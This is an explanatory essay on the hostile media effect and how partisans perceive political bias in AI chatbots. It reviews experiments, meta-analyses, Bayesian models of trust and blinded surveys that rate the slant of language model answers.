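# How partisans perceive bias in AI models, and what this does to trust and public oversight

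## The hostile media effect and the question it raises about AI

The hostile media effect is the tendency of partisans on opposing sides to see the same balanced coverage as biased against them. A partisan here is anyone committed to one side of a dispute, whether a party, a cause or a nation. Psychologists demonstrated the effect in 1985 with television news, and communication researchers have since found it in reports about strikes, elections and genetically modified food. People now have the same kind of dispute about bias in large language models (AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language) and in the chatbots built on them, such as ChatGPT.

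Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should tighten its gun laws. The chatbot gives three arguments for and three against, at equal length, with no verdict. A campaigner for gun control reads the answer and complains that it dignifies the gun lobby's talking points. A gun owner reads the same answer and complains that it treats gun ownership as a problem to manage. They may disagree because they hold different convictions. The answer may also lean one way in its wording or choice of facts, in which case one of the complaints is correct. Or the readers may be reacting to what they believe about the company behind the chatbot. The gun owner, for example, may have heard that it sides with the other party and read the answer in that light. All three explanations can be true at once, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

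Slant is a systematic tilt of a model's answers toward one side, measured against a stated standard, such as equal space for each party's arguments. Perceived slant is the tilt that readers report seeing, regardless of how much slant other measures find. A source cue is information about who made a text or a model, such as a brand, party or country, that may change how people judge it. A blinded rating removes the source cue by having people judge an answer without knowing which model or company produced it.

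The source readers attribute an article to can reverse the direction of the bias they see in it. A review chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* describes an Indonesian experiment by Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2007). Students who thought an article came from a Muslim newspaper saw a bias against Christians, while students who thought the same article came from a Christian newspaper saw a bias against Muslims.

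### The Beirut experiment

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) tested whether partisans see news coverage as biased against their own side. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the researchers had telephoned 160 registered voters. Two-thirds called the media fair, but 89 percent of those who saw favoritism thought it ran against their own candidate. Follow-up studies using particular articles found no general tendency to see hostile bias, but few participants felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over. The researchers needed an issue that people still cared about, so they used American television reports on the September 1982 massacre of civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. Lebanese Christian militiamen carried out the massacre after Israeli forces had moved into West Beirut, and the reports covered both the killings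 and Israel's share of the blame at length.

They recruited 144 Stanford students, some through pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Sixty-eight described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22 percent of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57 percent. Everyone watched the same six segments of network news, totaling 36 minutes, mostly in small groups of students with differing views, and then filled in a questionnaire.

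| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favorable / unfavorable | 16% / 57% | 19% / 54% | 42% / 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

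Each camp thought the programs favored the other, expected the coverage to turn undecided viewers against its own side, and inferred that the editors personally favored the other side.

The *Oxford Handbook* chapter reports that neutral students found the coverage relatively balanced, but their average rating was 3.8, below the midpoint of 5, and their answers on every item were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group. Vallone and colleagues warned against taking this as showing that the pro-Israeli complaint was right. American opinion generally favored Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realizing it, and the neutral students who knew most about the conflict were midway between the two partisan groups. The researchers had no independent measure of the coverage's fairness and left that judgment to others.

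Everyone in the experiment saw the same tapes, so the gap of nearly four points between the camps has to come from the viewers. The coverage may well have been slanted too, but the experiment doesn't show where it stood on the scale. Likewise, when two people disagree about whether the same chatbot answer is biased, the difference comes from them, and their disagreement doesn't show whether the answer is biased.

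### Why the two camps saw different programs

One explanation is that partisans hold coverage to different standards. Someone convinced that the truth lies almost wholly on one side will find a report that gives both sides equal weight unfair, because in their view it misstates the evidence. On this account, the two camps agree about what a report contains but disagree about what would make it fair.

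But the Stanford students disagreed about what the programs contained, and their counts of favorable and unfavorable references differed. Even when Vallone and colleagues statistically controlled for perceived content, the camps still differed in how biased they found the coverage. They concluded that differing standards and differing perceptions both contributed.

Partisans could come to perceive the same coverage differently in more than one way. Under selective recall, they remember hostile passages better than friendly ones. Under selective categorization, both camps remember the same passages but classify them differently. For example, one viewer thinks a report of an official denial is fair to the accused, while another thinks it insinuates guilt. The 1985 percentages fit either account, since a student who reported 57 percent unfavorable references may have forgotten friendly ones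 or counted neutral ones as hostile.

Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004) compared the three mechanisms in a field experiment with 87 supporters and 63 opponents of genetically modified food. They found signs of both selective categorization and different standards, but only categorization appeared to explain why the two groups disagreed about bias. Ariyanto and colleagues reviewed the earlier experiments and found no support for selective recall.

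Categorization would clearly be the best-supported explanation of the hostile media effect if not for an older result. In *The Causes of Hostile Media Judgments*, Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1994) showed television coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and of abortion to partisans on both issues, then tested their memory and their judgments of bias. The effect reappeared for the Middle East but was inconsistent for abortion. Subjects tended to categorize items as favorable to their own view, which should have weakened the effect. A prior belief that the media are biased, combined with the subject's position on the issue, accounted for the hostile judgments. The *Oxford Handbook* chapter still favors categorization because of later, stricter tests, which seems reasonable but not certain to be right.

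The finding about prior beliefs means that part of partisans' reaction to coverage forms before they read it. Partisans also have prior beliefs about bias in chatbots. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that Republicans who had received no warning about bias were still more likely than Democrats to call ChatGPT biased against their party.

How people are asked about bias also affects how much they report. Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, gave 102 people a news article about a knife attack on Israelis. They reported less bias when they judged specific features, such as the headline or word choice, with the article in front of them than when they judged the whole article from memory. Those who gave the overall judgment first then found more bias in the details, as if looking for ways to justify it. Litovsky varied both the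 specificity of the question and access to the text, so it is hard to know which of them reduced the reported bias.

### When both sides see the same tilt

Balanced texts are hard to write and harder to certify as balanced, and much real coverage does lean. Researchers therefore also study a weaker pattern, the relative hostile media effect, in which both sides see a text as leaning the same way but disagree about how far. For example, on the scale from the Beirut experiment, pro-Israeli viewers might average 6 and pro-Arab viewers 8. Both groups would then think the report favors Israel, but the pro-Arab viewers would think it does so far more. Gunther, Christen and colleagues (2001), in *Congenial Public, Contrary Press, and Biased Estimates of the Climate of Opinion*, found a relative effect in a dispute over laboratory research on primates. Each side judged news articles to be less favorable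 to its own position than the other side judged them to be.

The pattern also appears with openly opinionated news. In three online experiments, *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* found that audiences noticed more bias in opinionated programs than in ordinary news. But partisans who agreed with the program noticed less bias than nonpartisans did, and much less than opponents did.

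The relative form of the effect suits AI better than the original because researchers can study how people react to an answer without first proving it neutral. It also gives a reason not to treat ratings of actual models as measures of the models alone. If Democrats and Republicans both say that a model leans left, their agreement on the direction is some evidence about the model, but the gap between their ratings reflects differences between the raters.

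### How large the effect is

Hansen and Kim pooled 34 studies in a 2011 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of .296 between partisans' side and the bias they perceived, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .223 to .367. Squaring the correlation suggests that the reader's side accounts for roughly 9 percent of the variation in ratings. These figures are as reported in Krismer's *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna that sharply criticizes the meta-analysis for its statistical methods and for combining unlike studies. Some of the 34 studies showed everyone the same text, while others asked people about news coverage in general, which makes it impossible to tell whether the two sides had the same coverage in mind.

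Krismer's preregistered meta-analysis included only experiments with a fixed text, two opposed groups and a scale that recorded the direction of the bias. Across 46 comparisons from 23 studies, the average gap between the two sides was 0.67 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.93). These stricter criteria produced an estimate close to what Hansen and Kim's correlation implies.

Effect sizes vary widely around the average. About four-fifths of the variation is between studies, and effects have shrunk over the years. The Beirut experiment found an effect of 2.24 standard deviations, the largest of all 46 comparisons and more than three times the mean. The effect was that large because there had been a recent massacre and the sample included committed student activists. Most readers of most texts will differ by much less.

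### Involvement and reach

Results may vary between studies partly because participants cared more in some than in others. Among the Stanford partisans, those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side, with correlations of .31 in the pro-Israeli group and .41 in the pro-Arab group. An informed viewer is better equipped to notice what a report left out. But these students were also more emotionally involved, and the two traits overlapped too much for the data to separate them cleanly.

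People with a direct stake in a dispute can see even a carefully balanced article as biased against their side. For *Hostile Media Perceptions*, Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther (2002) put together an article about the 1997 Teamsters strike at the delivery company UPS. They gave each side about equal space and let each speak first equally often, and neutral students in a pretest called the article unbiased. Questionnaires came back from 84 UPS managers and 51 union members, and both groups found the article slanted against their own side.

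Reach, the size of the audience a reader imagines for a text, bears on why partisans denounce mixed evidence in one setting and claim it as their own in another, which had puzzled researchers from the start. In an older line of experiments, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same mixed evidence, and each group took it as support for its own view. Psychologists call this habit biased assimilation, and it is the opposite of hostile perception.

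Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, varied only what readers believed about the source of a text. Everyone read the same words about genetically modified food, but some believed they came from a national newspaper and others from a college student's essay. According to UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences' *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, the hostile perception disappeared in the essay version, and on some measures partisans saw the essay as favoring them. Krismer calculated that the gap between the two sides was 0.81 standard deviations for the newspaper and 0.12, not reliably different from zero, for the essay. Gunther did not think this showed that the press was unbiased, and pointed out that news can be biased as well as audiences.

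The usual explanation is that partisans worry about how other people will be influenced. When they read a student essay, they ask whether it supports what they already think, but they read a national newspaper defensively because they picture it reaching a large and impressionable public. Authorship seems to matter separately. Litovsky recounts a later experiment that varied author and audience independently, in which either a student author or a small audience was enough to remove the effect.

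The pooled evidence is less clear-cut than these experiments. Krismer found an average gap of 0.71 for texts with a large presumed audience and 0.20 for texts with a small one, but the second figure came from only three studies, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two meta-analyses also differ on involvement. Hansen and Kim found larger effects among more involved participants, while Krismer found no reliable difference when classifying involvement by whether researchers had screened out people with moderate attitudes.

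### What changes with a chatbot

Almost all of this research used texts that looked public and came from an identifiable author or outlet. A chatbot's answer is private, and usually only the person who asked for it reads it. If presumed reach drives hostile perceptions, partisans should treat such an answer like the student essay and see it as favorable to their side. But a user may be thinking about the model instead of the answer, and may know that millions of people use it. We cannot learn from experiments with newspapers and essays which audience the user has in mind.

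Answers also vary between users, depending on the wording of the question and what the user said earlier, and they often change from one attempt to the next. Two partisans who accuse the same chatbot of opposite biases may have read different texts, and both may have described theirs accurately. Their disagreement would then not be evidence of a hostile media effect. To detect one, a researcher has to show both partisans the same answer, just as Vallone and colleagues showed both sides the same videotape.

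Finally, the Stanford students readily attributed hostile opinions to the programs' editors, but a chatbot's answer has no named author or editor to suspect. Some readers may therefore assume the chatbot is impartial. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) offers some support for this idea, finding that an AI byline lowered perceptions of hostile bias in an article on gun regulation. Other readers may judge the answer by the company that trained the chatbot, the politics of the people who run that company, or the country where it is based.

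## The view that perceived bias comes from the reader

One view is that the bias partisans perceive in an answer depends mainly on what they already believe about the issue and the speaker, and much less on the words. The best-known evidence for this is a 1985 study in which Stanford students disagreed about the slant of identical tapes.

The psychologist Lee Ross, one of the three researchers behind that experiment, later worked with Andrew Ward to explain why people might react this way. They attributed the reaction to naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are. People who believe this expect other reasonable people with the same information to agree with them. When others keep disagreeing, they may assume those people haven't heard the facts or can't reason from them. If neither seems likely, they conclude that ideology or self-interest is distorting the others' view.

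A partisan who objects to a balanced answer about gun laws can go through the same steps and conclude that its author isn't impartial. The reader doesn't feel that an opinion has entered into this reasoning, and so says "this is biased" rather than "I disagree." Hearing that the other side complains too doesn't help much, because the reader already has an explanation for those complaints.

The readers who complain most about bias may also be the least reliable judges of it. The Benton Institute's *Biased News Media or Biased Readers?* summarizes an experiment in which readers' own bias distorted their ratings of news, and those who most distrusted the media tended to be the most biased. Their distrust may have skewed their ratings, or it may have developed over years of judging news that way.

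### Putting a machine in the author's place

If partisans see hostility because they suspect the author of siding with their opponents, a text without a human author should look less hostile. Researchers have tested this by changing only the byline of a news item.

One reason to expect an effect was the machine heuristic, which the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed in 2008. It is a mental shortcut by which people assume that whatever a machine produces is objective and free of ideology. Sundar was building on his 2001 study with Clifford Nass, in which people found news more credible when they thought a machine had selected it.

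*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* provides the clearest support for this view, with two preregistered experiments on gun regulation involving 1,197 Americans in total. Everyone read the same *USA Today*-style article, with three arguments for stricter regulation and three against. The byline named a journalist, an AI, or both. The AI byline reduced perceived hostility by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Adding the journalist's name to the AI byline removed the average effect.

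Two details of the method limit these results. First, the researchers dropped about a fifth of their recruits, mostly for failing a check on whether they had noticed who wrote the article. Ordinary readers often skip the byline, so the effect is probably smaller outside the laboratory. Second, the questions were about the author, for instance whether someone who opposes gun regulations had written the article. People may find it odd to attribute a position on guns to a program, so they could answer "no" even if they found the article biased.

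*Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) also found that a machine byline reduced perceived bias, but participants liked and trusted human journalists more than AI ones. Evidently, people don't necessarily trust a writer more when they see it as less biased.

Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, found no such reduction. Their 511 participants each read 15 headlines about Donald Trump on an invented news site. The researchers used a language model to produce headlines that leaned against Trump, in his favor or neither way, and checked the direction of each in a pretest. The byline credited a staff reporter, an automated journalism algorithm, or both. Participants rated each headline from −5 (strongly biased against Trump) to +5 (strongly biased in his favor).

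| Headlines | Algorithm byline: Trump opponents | Algorithm byline: Trump supporters | Human byline: Trump opponents | Human byline: Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Trump | −1.95 | −3.02 | −1.98 | −2.91 |
| Neutral | 0.51 | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.10 |
| For Trump | 1.51 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Supporters and opponents differed over the slanted headlines in the way the relative hostile media effect predicts, whether the byline named an algorithm or a reporter. The gap between them was slightly wider under the algorithm's byline, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Jia and Liu had predicted a wider gap under the reporter's byline because they expected people to find a human reporter more credible, and a more credible source to provoke more hostility. People did find the reporter more credible, but this did not provoke more hostility.

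The studies may disagree because they differ in topic, length of text and year, but the most plausible cause is that they measured different things. Participants in the gun experiments answered questions about the author's position, and the *Cronkite* study's result also concerns the journalists, whereas the table shows ratings of the headlines themselves. A machine byline may make readers less suspicious of the author's motives without changing how they interpret the text.

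### Where the machine heuristic fails

In both experiments, the AI byline lowered perceived hostility among people with negative attitudes toward AI, by 0.80 and 0.71 points, but had no reliable effect among those with positive attitudes. The researchers had predicted the opposite. If the heuristic explained the gun results, people with positive attitudes should have responded most to the byline. After seeing the data, the researchers suggested that the skeptics hadn't expected a machine to write so competently and judged it more favorably as a result. The attitude scale also included questions such as whether AI will benefit humankind, and someone can doubt that while still assuming that machines are impartial.

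Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, measured how strongly 233 people believed in the heuristic that machines are objective, and showed them a short tweet from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in machine objectivity saw less bias in the tweet, but in the full sample, perceived bias did not differ significantly between the two profiles. A difference appeared only among the strong believers, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. They suspect that people still notice whether a source is human or AI but no longer judge it differently because of that.

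Even readers who think machines are neutral may not prefer them to partisan journalists. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans pairs of mock social media posts and asked which headline they trusted more and which they would rather read. The posts came from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or an invented outlet called "AI News." People rated AI-attributed news as badly as news from the other side's outlets, although the researchers had expected it to rank between those outlets and the ones on their own side. This held whether or not the topic was polarizing, and regardless of people's prior views of AI. Because the study measured trust and willingness to read, its results are compatible with the *Cronkite* finding that people can think a machine is less biased and still not want its news.

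The gun experiments also took place in September and November 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. Participants judged an unfamiliar AI with a made-up name. People who now use a well-known chatbot may have firm opinions about the company that makes it, and those opinions could easily outweigh a general belief that machines are fair.

### Taking opponents for bots

In other settings, partisans associate machines with the other side. *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse* (Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz, 2023) reports four studies with 1,986 Americans about bots, the automated accounts that pose as people on social media. In the first study, participants rated tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Republicans gave liberal tweets an average of 3.69, compared with 3.17 from Democrats. Conservative tweets averaged 4.39 among Democrats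 and 3.82 among Republicans.

The second study used real tweets, half from a Russian influence operation, which the researchers counted as bots, and half from accounts that a detection tool had scored as very likely human. Participants could tell the two apart to some extent, rating the Russian tweets 4.26 on average and the human ones 3.29. But the partisan gap in ratings was the same size for both kinds.

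The two parties were not equally suspicious. Republicans in the first two studies rated liberal and conservative tweets as about equally bot-like, so the effect there came partly from Democrats suspecting conservative tweets. That may have been reasonable, since bots around the 2016 election mostly supported conservative causes. In the third study, about tweets disputing the 2016 and 2020 election results, the parties differed over the pro-Trump tweets but not reliably over the pro-Clinton ones. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020) also found an asymmetry in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots*, where the 656 participants had more trouble classifying conservative profiles. A third team found in *Not our kind of crowd!* that partisanship distorts people's ability to identify bots.

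Calling an opponent a bot gives people a reason not to consider what the opponent said. In the fourth study, participants read a tweet praising a politician from the other party, and the researchers told half of them that a bot had posted it. Trust in the message averaged 1.72 on a seven-point scale in that group and 3.02 among those who thought a human had written it.

The machine heuristic and these seemingly opposite results can both hold if readers consider who is behind the machine. JAMIE worked for a middle-of-the-road newspaper, and no one was obviously controlling it. A political bot has an operator with an agenda, which readers assume is hostile. Readers could see a chatbot either way, depending on what they believe about its maker.

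### How a rational reader reaches the same verdict

Readers can perceive bias even when they reason well, as the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) show in *Media Bias and Reputation*. They start from a reader who wants only the truth but doesn't know how good a source is. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will sensibly conclude that the newspaper is probably unreliable. In general, someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability will think better of a source whose reports match what they already believed.

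Their model is about a source's accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to the direction of its tilt, as a constructed example shows. A disputed question has two possible answers, A and B, one of which is true. A reader is 90 percent sure that it is A. Before asking a chatbot, the reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is honest, a 25 percent chance that it is tilted toward A and a 25 percent chance that it is tilted toward B. An honest chatbot calls the evidence "mixed" 20 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. A tilted chatbot says "mixed" 60 percent of the time when the truth is against its side, which avoids an admission that the other side is right, and never says "mixed" when the truth favors its side.

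The chatbot answers that the evidence is mixed. The reader first estimates how likely each kind of source was to give that answer. For an honest source, the chance is 20 percent. A source tilted toward B says "mixed" only if A is true, and then 60 percent of the time. The reader thinks A is 90 percent likely to be true, so the chance is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent. A source tilted toward A says "mixed" only if B is true, so the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 percent. The reader then multiplies each chance by the starting probability for that kind of source and divides each product by the sum of all three to get the updated probabilities.

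| Kind of source | Starting probability | Chance of answering "mixed" | Product | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 20% | 0.100 | 40% |
| Tilted toward B | 25% | 54% | 0.135 | 54% |
| Tilted toward A | 25% | 6% | 0.015 | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.250 | 100% |

The reader now thinks it more likely than not that the chatbot favors the other side. A second reader, 90 percent sure of B, does the same calculation with the sides reversed and concludes that there is a 40 percent chance the chatbot is honest, a 54 percent chance it is tilted toward A and a 6 percent chance it is tilted toward B. Both readers started with the same opinion of the chatbot, read the same answer and made no mistakes. People can therefore disagree about bias without being irrational, though either reader could still have had poor grounds for being 90 percent sure.

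An undecided reader, who gives each side a 50 percent chance, would also end up 40 percent sure that the chatbot is honest, with the remaining 60 percent split evenly between the two tilts. In this example, readers' conviction affects which way they think the chatbot leans, but not how much they distrust it. The answer also doesn't change anyone's mind about the question, because a "mixed" answer has a 25 percent chance of appearing whether A or B is true. The first reader therefore remains 90 percent sure of A.

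Suspicion also builds up over repeated questions. Suppose the first reader asks about a second, unrelated dispute, is again 90 percent sure that the same political side is right, and is again told that the evidence is mixed. The reader's estimate of the probability that the chatbot is honest falls to 21 percent, and the estimate that it favors the other side rises to 78 percent. A model that gives balanced answers on every controversial topic could therefore lose the trust of politically committed users on both sides.

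The result depends on how often the reader expects honest sources to hedge. If the reader knows that honest chatbots call the evidence mixed 60 percent of the time, the first such answer leaves a 67 percent chance that the chatbot is honest and a 30 percent chance that it is tilted toward B. The reader still suspects a tilt toward B, but now has more reason to think the chatbot is honest.

If both readers learned that A was true, their disagreement would end. They could rule out a tilt toward A, and both would put 40 percent on an honest source and 60 percent on one tilted toward B. This kind of feedback plays a large role in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, in which news companies slant reports toward what customers already believe in order to look reliable. They slant less when the facts are likely to come out, as with weather forecasts or sports results. Customers rarely get such feedback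 about tax policy or a foreign war, which are more like the questions on which people accuse chatbots of bias.

### Small biases and motivated ones

Readers who cannot check whether a source is accurate can still compare it with their own reasoning. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models readers who do this over many news items and assume that their own reasoning is unbiased. That assumption is close to a mathematical version of naive realism. In the model, a small bias in the reader can produce a large difference in trust.

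In its simplest version, the reader estimates a source's accuracy, meaning its correlation with the truth, by the formula

estimated accuracy = (*aα* + *bβ*) / *a*

Here *a* is the correlation of the reader's own reasoning with the truth, and *b* is its correlation with the party line. The source's correlations with the truth and the party line are *α* and *β*. The reader can observe the numerator, which is how closely the source matches the reader's reasoning. Readers divide by *a* alone because they assume *b* is zero.

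Suppose that *a* is 0.1, because most people can work out little about climate or election fraud unaided, and that *b* is only 0.05. The reader correctly estimates the accuracy of a neutral source at 0.8. But they estimate 0.9 for a partisan source on their own side with an accuracy of 0.5 and a tilt of 0.8, and 0.1 for an equally accurate source with the opposite tilt. The reader therefore trusts the partisan source on their side more than the more accurate neutral one. Gentzkow and colleagues find that reading a wide range of sources doesn't necessarily correct this and can make it worse.

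Real readers are not purely rational, however. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) describes an experiment designed to separate motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them, from sound inference. Participants gave a median guess, a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, for facts about political topics including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. A source then told them that the truth was higher, or lower, than their guess. Because participants considered both equally likely, a rational participant should have learned nothing about the source from the message. Participants' politics nevertheless affected which messages they believed. The Bayesian account shows that partisans could disagree about bias without motivated reasoning, but Thaler's results suggest that it is usually present as well.

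### The trouble with agreement

The main objection is that if partisans supplied the slant themselves, each side should see a balanced answer as favoring the other, but in blinded ratings of language models, raters from both parties tend to report a tilt in the same direction. Hiding the model's name removes one source of suspicion, but the readers in the worked example inferred the tilt from the answer itself and would do the same in a blinded test.

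Jia and Liu's table suggests that the view is only partly right. Trump's supporters and opponents reached opposite verdicts only on the neutral headlines. They agreed on which way the slanted headlines leaned but differed on how far. The headlines also affected the ratings more than the reader's politics did. Under the human byline, replacing anti-Trump headlines with pro-Trump ones moved supporters' average rating by 4.1 points and opponents' by 3.4, while the two groups never differed by more than about one point on the same type of headline. If blinded ratings of models follow this pattern, the view explains only the gap between the parties' ratings.

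A defender could reply that the agreement comes from reputation. Blinded raters usually still know that they are reading an AI's answer, and both parties may have heard that AI leans one way. In the worked example, the reader who is 90 percent sure of B would conclude that a "mixed" answer more likely came from a source tilted toward B than from one tilted toward A only if they already thought a tilt toward B was more than nine times as likely. For a reader who is 60 percent sure of B, just over 1.5 times as likely would be enough. Reputation could therefore plausibly explain agreement among people with mild opinions, but it is a much less convincing explanation when committed partisans agree that a model leans toward their own side.

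## The view that perceived bias comes from the model

A simpler view is that readers see a slant in a model's answers because the answers are slanted. If so, people who disagree about politics should still agree on which way an answer leans, even when they don't know its source. They should also rate some models as more slanted than others, and their ratings should change when the answers change.

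A model can pick up a slant without anyone intending it. Schaul (2026) explains in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that companies choose a model's training text, hire workers to score its answers, and write standing instructions for it. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor who studies technology and polarization, told Schaul that the training data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies. Deferring to experts can also give a model a slant. In the United States, a model that repeats what most economists think about tariffs, or what most climate scientists think about warming, will often end up closer to the Democrats.

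### Unnamed answers, rated by both parties

The best evidence for this view comes from a 2025 survey by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, Americans compared the answers in pairs, without seeing the models' names, and judged their partisan slant. The 10,007 respondents made 180,126 judgments, or about 18 each.

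Other researchers had given models political quizzes and scored the replies. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Hall thought this too unlike the way people use chatbots. In the survey, respondents read prose answers to questions a user might plausibly ask, such as whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. Respondents rated one answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as left-leaning. It supported abolition because execution gives people no second chance, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall's essay about the project, reports that respondents rated an answer to the same question from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

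On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a smaller one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Both Democrats and Republicans rated the models of Elon Musk's company xAI as having the second-strongest left slant, despite xAI advertising them as unbiased.

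Harrison also reports that the models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This is hard to reconcile with the results by party, in which Democrats perceived a slant in the models of all but one company, and Republicans in those of every company. Those slants may have been very small, or the researchers may have calculated the two sets of averages differently.

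Republicans and Democrats both saw a left slant, but Republicans saw a larger one, as in the relative hostile media effect. Readers' politics can explain that difference, but can't easily explain why Democrats saw a left slant at all.

The differences in perceived slant between companies must come mostly from the models' answers. Respondents didn't know which company's model they were reading, so company reputations can't explain the differences. xAI's reputation would also have put it at the opposite end of the ranking. Respondents in both parties may have heard that AI leans left, but that belief should have affected every answer in the same way, so it couldn't have made OpenAI's models look four times as slanted as Google's.

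Reputation could still have shifted all the ratings together. If every respondent expected AI to lean left and rated each answer slightly further left because of that, the ranking of the models would be the same, but the ones that appeared neutral would lean right. The survey is therefore much better at showing where models stand relative to one another than relative to neutral. Hall accepts something close to this in *AI's Political Architecture*, which argues that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer and that researchers can only compare the slant of different answers.

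The researchers repeated the survey with the major models available by late summer 2025. Respondents again rated all of them except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and this time they rated xAI's Grok furthest left. Republicans saw more left slant in every model than Democrats and independents did. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. This still supports the view, but less strongly than the earlier result of seven companies out of eight, and it suggests that the parties' agreement depends on which models they rate.

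### Changing the answers

Answers from some models look more slanted than answers from others. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the same models to take a neutral stance and asked respondents to rate the resulting answers.

Respondents saw less slant in the new answers and thought they were better. The Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived left slant fell particularly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. The respondents' politics and beliefs about AI were the same for both sets of answers, so the improvement has to come from the text.

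It is less clear what in the text produced this effect. The neutral answers used words such as "balance," "complex" and "sides" more often, which can signal fairness without changing how much space each side's arguments get. In at least one case, the content also changed. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. A study would need to vary these words and the arguments separately to find out how much each contributes.

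On average, the survey's respondents were less suspicious of more ambivalent answers, contrary to the idea that balanced answers make even rational readers suspicious if they are sure of one side. Many respondents may not have had strong convictions about the topics, or they may have expected an honest source to hedge when a question depends on values.

In the later survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. Each party still rated answers slanted toward its own side higher than the other party did.

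### Whether readers mistake facts for slant

People may call an accurate answer biased because they dislike the facts in it. If that explains the survey results, a company that adjusted its model until nobody complained would make it less truthful.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't think people who see slant are just objecting to inconvenient facts, for two reasons. Most of the topics they studied involve tradeoffs between values, which facts alone can't resolve. Two people can agree on how many murders the death penalty deters and still disagree about whether the state should execute anyone. They also point out that Republicans, Democrats and independents all saw slant on many topics. If people were just objecting to inconvenient facts, one would expect the complaints about left slant to come overwhelmingly from Republicans.

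The first reason is persuasive for a topic like the death penalty, and the second is good evidence that Republican resentment didn't produce the result. However, a Democrat who calls an answer left-leaning may only have noticed that it matches what Democrats usually say, and may also think it is correct. The parties' agreement shows that readers can recognize which side an answer favors, but not that the answer is unfair.

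Hall concedes part of this. Users may consider an answer neutral when it is factually wrong, and Hall told Harrison that accuracy may need to outweigh perceptions of slant on some matters of fact or principle. The researchers planned a further study on questions where the facts are clear. Hall thinks respondents in that study may perceive a plain factual tone as biased.

### The *Washington Post* test

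Companies have replaced most of the models in these surveys. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put the same questions to newer models and had a reporter, instead of a survey panel, judge the answers. The reporter checked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both (Schaul). This measures slant against a stated standard rather than readers' perceptions.

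The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Gemini presented both sides more than 90 percent of the time. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* gives the versions as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43 percent of the time and both sides 57 percent. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often.

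A chatbot's political leaning evidently doesn't always match its maker's intentions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how conservative social media companies have built their own chatbots to counter the liberal bias of mainstream ones. One of these companies, Gab, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles. In the *Post*'s test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok may lean left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their output, which could also explain Arya's results.

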